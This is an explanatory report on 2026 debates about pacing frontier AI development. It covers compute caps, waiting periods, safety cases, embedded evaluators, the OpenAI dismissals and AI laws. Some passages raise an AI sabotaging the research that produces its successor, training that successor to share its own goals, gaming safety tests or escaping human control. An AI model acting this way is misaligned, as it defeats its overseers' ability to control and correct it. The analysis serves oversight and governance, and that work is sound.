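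Those who oppose slowing down have several reasons. Trump blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that "won't happen." Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump and his allies regard the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips companies need to move quickly, told a conference that month to "run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

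If the danger is small, these opponents have a good case, because waiting would do more harm than good. The break-in two months earlier did little damage, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss completely. Someone who accepts that the danger is large can still favor speed by arguing that the likely winner is much more careful than its rivals. In the invented example, if a rival carries a 20% risk, waiting is a mistake once that rival has more than an 11% chance of arriving first. This argument supports going only as fast as the leader must to stay ahead.

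Some critics doubt the companies' motives instead. Huxiu suggests that Anthropic wants to profit from writing the rules, that OpenAI needs relief from its spending on computing, and that Musk wants time for xAI to catch up. Such motives would not refute Amodei's argument, because a slowdown can benefit both the companies and everyone else. But they would give outsiders a reason to check what kind of slowdown the companies propose, since a leading company would prefer one that keeps it ahead.

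In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and describes the current contest among a few unrestrained companies as a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning and is about to sell shares to the public.

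## Would direct limits on speed work better than thresholds?

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the pace of automated AI development. This was a request for the means to slow development rather than for a slowdown.

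Direct limits on speed would probably gain more time than thresholds alone, because they apply before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. But the limits companies have accepted so far are too short to gain much time, and someone still has to judge the risk before lifting a limit.

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring. Since then, most of the discussion has been about three mechanisms.

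### Safety cases, waiting periods and compute caps

Pacing by safety case keeps the if-then form of the companies' own frameworks but gives outsiders more power. Before deploying a model, the developer argues that it won't cause harm or escape human control. Independent auditors examine the argument, and if it doesn't convince them, the developer must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns. Lifland and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious version, in which a government could set a ceiling on risk, for instance a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A 1% monthly risk would add up to about 11% over a year.

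A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous. For a fixed time after training ends, the developer may not use the model in research that makes later models more capable, though its researchers can keep using older models. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. Lifland and colleagues suggest about nine months. A freeze is a stricter variant that bars any model above a chosen level of ability from doing any AI research.

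A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer may spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it would work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one common unit.
3. It classifies each job according to whether it helps to make models more capable. This covers experiments, preparing data, training, and any use of AI models in support of those.
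4. It publishes the totals regularly, and an independent auditor checks them.
5. It moves computing power out of capability research until the share is under the cap.

Their illustration shows how much would change at a single company under a cap of about 20%.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
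| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The "before" figure counted toward the cap is 66%, because the company also trains on some of its models' output for customers. The capped company would have far more computing power to sell, which could make a cap easier to accept than a pause.

The third step is the difficult one because much safety research also makes models more capable, and a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore count doubtful work as capability research, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up progress. Lifland and colleagues would avoid the classification problem by reserving perhaps 70% of computing power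 for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. A company could still use the safety share for capability research, but its rivals would get the results.

### The case against relying on safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares pacing by safety case to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. A late stop also leaves little time to negotiate with other countries, which may not believe a company that promises to stop later. A company that makes a sacrifice by slowing down now is easier to believe.

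Westover's second objection is that a developer close to building a dangerous model already has methods, data and weights that a hostile state could steal, and refusing to deploy the model does not protect them. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, goes further in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Speaking for himself, he argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a system partway through a period of rapid self-improvement, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

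This objection is strongest against rules that apply only at deployment. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment, including of security, whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. That assessment would reveal poor protection of the weights, but it would be less likely to reveal the theft of a research idea discovered between one model and the next, since the idea might not belong to any model under assessment. Westover grants that weak security doesn't prove companies should stop today, because it might be better to continue until their models can help secure their systems, and then pause.

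The most serious objection is Westover's argument that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. OpenAI's description of full safety cases as an aspiration supports this objection, as does the trouble METR and Anthropic had deciding whether a factor of 1.97 was below two. The rule could also discourage useful tests, because a company has a reason not to run a hacking test if a bad result can halt development.

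Westover would rather start with crude limits that need little judgment, such as a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on the computing power spent on such research. The cap could be zero, or 10% of the computing power companies have at the end of 2026. The time gained would go into security, alignment, a better science of risk assessment and an attempt at an international agreement.

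### The case for tying restraint to risk

A limit on speed slows harmless and dangerous work alike, and it doesn't require the developer to build any safeguards. A company could sit out a 90-day waiting period without learning anything about its model, then use the model to develop its successor. Under a risk-based rule, the company must wait until it has solved the safety problem, so it benefits from solving it sooner.

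Lifland and colleagues accept much of this. They think a well-run ceiling on risk would be ideal, though they would introduce it last because it needs the most preparation. It would give companies a reason to agree on AI methods that were safer but ten times less efficient, since each company's measured risk would fall. It would also let them advance when the evidence was good and use the better models for safety research. But they worry that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse risk estimates, because the estimates are subjective. Westover, from the same organization, similarly warns that auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

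A ceiling on risk also doesn't set how long the wait will be, which is a problem if a rival is catching up. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both to keep risk under a ceiling and to finish development by a deadline. If safety research turns out to be slow, the regulator may have to break one promise to keep the other. A fixed waiting period is more predictable, but only because the regulator makes no promise about risk.

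According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues for blocking internal deployment instead of moving computing power away from capability research. He mostly has in mind a system in which a risk assessment decides when to block. This approach is attractive partly because it targets a particularly dangerous step, when a model first gets access to the code and systems that will produce its successor. Keeping new models out of research delays the point at which an AI could sabotage that research or train the next model to share its own goals. Under a compute cap, a company could still hand all its remaining research to its newest and least understood model.

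In their reply, elifland and romeo tentatively say compute caps are about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. There is no obvious reason not to add a risk-based block as well. A company could wait 60 days in every case, and longer if the auditors were still unconvinced.

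### Anthropic's speed limits of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities," Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research has that aim.

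Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Competition can justify some of the gap, since a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. But Amodei did not show that 14 days was the longest period the company could manage, and he wrote that Anthropic might lengthen it over time.

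Anthropic's other main step was to delay the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was still unsatisfactory in January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Although the figure doesn't show how serious those issues were, it does show that Anthropic had a lot of security work to do before it started training a stronger model. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

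Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

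Anthropic may soon publish a firmer position on pace. In its October 19 roadmap, the company acknowledged that policies against deploying dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it set January 15, 2027 as the target for a framework on pace and promised an explanation if it decided not to publish one. The company also hopes to start pretraining that month, but it has not made either step depend on the other.

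### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long these measures would delay various milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait |
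| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work; 37 days to superintelligence |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, measured to "dangerous capabilities" | No separate estimate |
| Compute cap of 15% | About a year, measured to the start of an "intelligence explosion" | No separate estimate |

The figures rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, not just major releases. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. Larsen and Dean also start their cap in January 2027 and call their estimate rough. Since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, their similar results don't independently confirm it.

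A waiting period slows research only a little at first because researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly older. Suppose a new model makes them twice as productive as the best model of six months earlier. A 60-day wait would then slow them by about 20%, and a 14-day wait by about 5%. If progress sped up until usefulness doubled every two months, the 60-day wait would halve their speed. The rule therefore slows research more the faster AI improves, and nobody has to measure the acceleration or declare that a threshold has been crossed. Amodei calls it a "control rod," after the rods that absorb neutrons to slow a nuclear reaction.

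The six-week pretraining delay slows progress by only two or three days because staff continue to find better methods in the meantime. When the run starts, it produces a better model than it would have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of the slowdown is slightly too low. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. If securing its systems prevents a theft, the delay will have done far more good than the slowdown alone.

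A compute cap takes effect immediately. Suppose a company's total computing power doubles every six months, and a 15% cap replaces the 66% share in Larsen and Dean's example. The company would always have about as much computing power for capability research as it would have had 13 months earlier without the cap, which is close to their estimate of a year's delay. But because the cap is a share of a growing total, after 13 months the company would be using as much computing power for capability research as it did before the cap. Westover's version is tied to the computing power available at the end of 2026, so the limit would not rise as the company's total grows.

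These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. In the invented example at the start, safeguards were three months late when models improved by two units a month. Two extra months would leave them one month late, and two extra weeks would still leave them about two and a half months late. Larsen and Dean don't think even a year is likely to be enough, and would use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

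A year may also be longer than the American lead, since Amodei says US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power. If capability research were capped at 15% of all American computing power, and China used 66% of its own for such research, the United States would still have about twice as much for it. But several American companies would share that amount, while China could pool its computing power in one project. If four companies shared it equally, each would have about half as much as the Chinese project. American restraint would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they learn from American models.

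### Who should give up computing power for safety?

Slowing down helps most if the developer devotes more computing power to safety in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that computing power should come from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. As in Gan's model of racing companies, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which here means a permanent loss of control over AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk.

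Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises total learning by only about a fifth.

Taking the extra computing power from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also means the developer runs risky models for more months. Research speed is also proportional to the square root of computing power, so halving the research share cuts speed to about 71% of its previous level and moves the finish from month 18 to month 22. The delay isn't longer because the developer's total computing power doubles every six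 months.

Gan then imagines a regulator that allows customers to lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, and allows no milestone to be delayed by more than a year. If all the extra computing power comes from customers at a constant rate, the safety share can rise from 5% to almost 15%. Using more of this computing power early works better, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

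This result weakens the case for direct speed limits, because most of the benefit came from doing more safety work and very little from going slower. At the same cost to customers, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

But the answer depends on how much computing power customers can use once capability research no longer needs its share. If they can use more than 63.5% of the total, they lose a lot when the finish is delayed, and they lose less by giving up computing power for safety along the way. If they can use less than that, capability research should give up some of its share as well.

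It also depends on how much the developer already spends on research. Above a research share of about 64%, the model favors slowing research however much customers could use later. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to something other than paying customers. If most of that is capability research, the model favors slowing research at Anthropic. Gan also cites a company figure that safety took about 6% of research computing power in one week of 2026. This gives some indication of the division METR was unable to check, though one week may not be typical.

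The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is a judgment. The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does, and that the regulator can see and control every use of computing power. Even under these assumptions, the policy leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe in the high-risk case, so nobody who believes the 75% figure could reasonably consider the policy sufficient.

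### What a limit should measure

The simplest speed limit would restrict the computing power a company may use to train any one model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that such a limit would miss much of the progress. In recent years, most of the growth in ability has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that began at that level would not have affected them. Public estimates of the computing power used to train these models have typically been too high.

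In the example from Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, so a company's effective compute would triple even if a limit held its training compute constant. If automated research raised the gain to 27-fold, as in the accelerated version of that example, the limit would barely slow growth in effective compute.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That favors a cap on all the computing power used for capability research, including experiments, over a limit on single training runs. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the same case from METR's findings. When AI makes researchers faster, their company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Once Tadepalli counts that growth separately, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls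 from 80% to less than half. In Tadepalli's equation, software progress scales with research computing power raised to the power of 0.45. Cutting that computing power from 66% of the total to 15% would roughly halve the rate of progress, even if the researchers and their AI assistants did as much work as before.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly concludes that if computing power grows half as fast, so will the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the calculation assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out a runaway improvement in software alone. If AI researchers learned to make large advances with few experiments, a compute cap would fail to slow progress when a slowdown was most needed.

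A company could instead limit a model's ability directly. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Lower loss means a better model, whether the improvement came from more chips or better algorithms. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. OpenAI published its loss figures in November, although they show competitors where it stands, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of the measurements behind these limits.

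However, loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay under a loss limit and still make its models much more dangerous in that stage. Kaplan lists three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss and wants any complete system to make up for them.

Pachocki's proposal is also a threshold, but it uses a number instead of a described danger and makes progress in monitoring the condition for continuing. The number would be harder to reinterpret under pressure than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize," but someone would still have to judge whether the monitoring milestone had been met. Outsiders would also have to check the figures, as they would for a waiting period or a compute cap. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance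 Tool* that a company could get around almost any of these limits by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

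## Who can hold a developer to its thresholds?

Among outsiders, only a government can force a frontier developer to respect a safety threshold, and no US or European law yet sets where that threshold must be. A company's board can overrule its managers but relies on them for most of its information. Evaluators now work inside some companies and see a great deal, but they can't stop a project, and the company can send them away. State laws require developers to follow the frameworks they publish but let them rewrite those frameworks.

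### Boards, trusts and safety officers

Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The February 2026 rewrite needed the same approval, so requiring a board vote doesn't guarantee that a rule will stay in place.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, who can replace the chief executive. The threat of replacement is powerful, but carrying it out would be a slow way to settle a dispute about one training run. When Anthropic described the Trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

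Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer sees more than the trustees do, and has several conflicting jobs under the company's policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. The policy does not protect the officer from dismissal.

A developer's management can easily replace the person who oversees its safety thresholds. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to other work, and the next head left the team within a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI announced neither change. The board's Safety and Security Committee is harder for management to remove, but it doesn't run the tests itself. The frameworks at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI leave decisions about thresholds to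 councils, leadership teams or risk owners within the company.

### What employees can report

Employees may be the first to notice that a company has quietly reinterpreted a threshold. At Anthropic, they can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to other recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, and Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them from retaliation.

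The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The promise protects criticism, but they must still keep technical information confidential.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover the outcomes of those procedures, so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report without judging whether they should have approved it.

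### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

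OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not disclose what they were or link them to METR or the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

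The researchers each describe a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
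- Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by monitors, and says that senior leaders knew and supported this.

In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press. They say OpenAI was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that they followed the rules in place at the time. They ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

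Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, especially if the rule is new or unclear. Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong will probably tell the next evaluator less. The recipients of Korbak and colleagues' letter included the Safety and Security Committee, which could examine the evidence in private and publish a finding.

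### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting such a team whatever its rivals did.

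The work had begun by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers can't check that material themselves.

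On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access. On November 16, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
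| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, some alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Main limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavorable; it must confirm what staff say informally unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

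Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not employee-like. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it difficult to hear from someone who thinks management is hiding a problem. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

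The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the Hugging Face break-in, and Transluce could not tell the public what it found in such a model. It can tell the board, whose Safety and Security Committee will receive its full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges the pilots welcome, credible and well short of what Altman promised. That seems right, particularly since METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for which outsiders previously had only the company's word.

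### Can the evaluators afford to be blunt?

METR is funded by donations, but it depends on companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses how that dependence affected an earlier pilot with several developers. METR let companies withdraw without publicity, challenged relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions. Each choice was reasonable if the alternative was no access, but together they favor the companies.

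In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also argues that METR's social ties to AI companies are so close that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

Better rules could reduce the problem of personal ties. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic already excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The lack of authority is harder to fix by private agreement. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, and the supervisor can order changes. METR can only publish its findings, though this does put some pressure on a developer. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research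 threshold. The publication may have made that declaration harder to postpone.

### How audited computing records would help

Evaluators can report what they see in the offices they visit, but a company that promises to slow down could do the forbidden work elsewhere. Lifland therefore proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to capability research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

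The auditors would check that the jobs on the chips they can see match the company's description. They would also check that there are no other chips by comparing the company's records with everything it has bought or rented.

Suppose a company has a million identical chips and has agreed to use at most 15% of them, or 150,000, for capability research. If it hides 50,000 chips from the auditors and uses them for that research too, it exceeds the limit by a third. Failing to count 5% of the chips can therefore undo much of a slowdown.

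Auditors need the same computing records to verify almost every other limit on pace. To confirm that a company is observing a waiting period, for example, they must check that no internal research job is using the new model and that staff aren't getting research help from the version sold to customers. They could also use the records to see whether research on better methods had slowed, which a delay to training runs alone doesn't guarantee.

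If companies published the figures, rivals and governments could see a slowdown without learning anyone's methods. Although the figures would not show whether the models were safe, they would show how a company divides its computing power between safety and capability, which METR was unable to check at Anthropic.

### What the laws require of a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a company's promises some legal weight. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, and they must comply with it. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each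 violation.

Under SB 53, a company may weaken its own threshold without anyone's permission, and the law sets no minimum standard for the threshold. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that would break the law by ignoring its threshold can therefore stay within the law by rewriting the threshold first and explaining why.

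Two details weaken the law further. First, companies can leave their strictest promises out of the document they use to comply. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent of the older Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt at the Critical level. A court might still give the voluntary documents some weight, especially since OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Second, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 needed less computing power than the law's 10²⁶ threshold, which suggests that many of them may not count as frontier models.

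New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and largely follows California's. Both let developers change their frameworks but require them to publish and justify any change within 30 days. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

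Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework without anyone noticing. But if auditors measure a company only against its own rules, a company with looser rules will pass more easily.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever thresholds they have chosen. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it must define unacceptable risk, proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and give regulators their safety framework and its updates, though the public may see only a summary.

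A signatory can change its threshold, but the European Commission can still find its safeguards too weak. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. But the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

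State law also gives employees some protection. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so the law might not protect an employee in Korbak's position.

### When Washington set the bar

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release without relying on the developer's framework. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI later limited the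 initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

No board, evaluator or state regulator has shown comparable power over a developer. But a company can't build safeguards for a threshold it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the models were safer after 19 days. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangement, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

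Three proposals in Congress would give such decisions a stronger legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
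- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI progress has doubled in speed, AI would advance as much in that time as it used to in three years.

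In his November essay, Amodei outlines a law that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a waiting period for new models. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees on both points. Liability covers harms that no threshold anticipated, but courts act after the damage is done, which is too late for a catastrophe.

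### Capture, arbitrary power and weak science

Opponents of regulation worry that leading companies will write rules that suit themselves. The risk is real, because regulators will need expertise that is concentrated in a few companies and the small groups that evaluate them. Costly audits could also burden new competitors more than established companies. The $500 million revenue cutoff in the state laws reduces that burden, and Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers. The risk of capture is a better argument against letting companies draft the details than against having a regulator, because without a regulator, companies already write their own thresholds.

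The June order gives more reason to fear arbitrary decisions. An official who can block a model without publishing a standard could favor a political ally or punish a critic, and cite safety as the reason. Congress could limit this by requiring published criteria and written reasons, and by allowing a quick appeal to a court. Those steps take time, so the regulator would also need the power to suspend a release for a few weeks while it makes its case.

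The hardest objection to answer is that the science is weak. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) complains that people talk of verifying and auditing before there is much to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the existing tests. A regulator who must approve or block models on that evidence will wrongly approve some and wrongly block others.

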